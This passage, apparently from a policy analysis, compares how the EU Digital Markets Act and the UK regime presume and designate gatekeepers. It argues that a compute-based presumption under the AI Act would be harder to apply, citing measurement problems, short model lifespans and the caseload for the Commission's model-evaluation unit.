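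Accepted rebuttals can also be challenged in court. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Opera loses EU court fight to have Microsoft Edge labelled a gatekeeper* that Opera, a rival browser maker, sued the Commission for not designating Edge and lost in September 2026. A rival or a campaign group might want to challenge an exemption under the AI Act in the same way, but it would first have to find out about the exemption, and the Commission does not have to publish it.

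The presumption changed which side was disadvantaged by the delay. ByteDance asked the General Court to suspend its designation while the case went on, and the court refused in February 2024. TikTok's duties began the next month and still applied when the Advocate General gave an opinion more than two and a half years later. If the Commission had needed to win in court first, TikTok would have had no gatekeeper duties during that time. The UK designations are too recent for a fair comparison of how much litigation each system produces.

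### Why AI models are a harder case

Counts of users and revenue come from a company's own records and stay roughly the same whoever does the counting. A company may still dispute the method, as Apple did when it argued over what counted as one App Store. In April 2025 the Commission withdrew Facebook Marketplace's designation because it had fewer than 10,000 business users in 2024. No comparable count can show that an AI model has stopped being highly capable. Somebody has to test the model, and the score depends partly on how they run the test.

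The DMA's figures also measure something close to what the law regulates. A platform with 125 million users is almost by definition an important route to customers, although there are exceptions, such as email. Training compute is less closely tied to capability, so a DMA-style presumption based on compute is likely to be wrong more often, and rebutting it will require more technical evidence.

The time frames in these laws also would not work for a model that its developer may replace within a year. The DMA requires three years of user figures before an entrenched position is presumed, and the UK law requires the CMA to look five years ahead. If the Commission took nine months over each model, as the CMA did over each company, many models would no longer be among the most advanced by the time it decided.

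The number of cases matters too. The CMA made three designations in its first year under the new law. If about 20 new models a year cross 10^25 FLOP, as the counts for 2025 suggested, and each investigation takes nine months, the Commission would have about 15 under way at any time:

20 × 0.75 = 15

That would leave the 36-person unit that evaluates models with fewer than three people per investigation, even if they did nothing else. A regulator could manage this only by investigating a few of the models. The UK system works tolerably well with that restriction because companies as large as Apple and Google are few and easy to find.

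If most of those 20 providers submitted serious rebuttals, the Commission would have to test nearly as many models under the presumption as it would if it had the burden of proof itself. The DMA has been fast partly because companies did not contest most designations. AI providers might contest more often, since more of them could have a good case.
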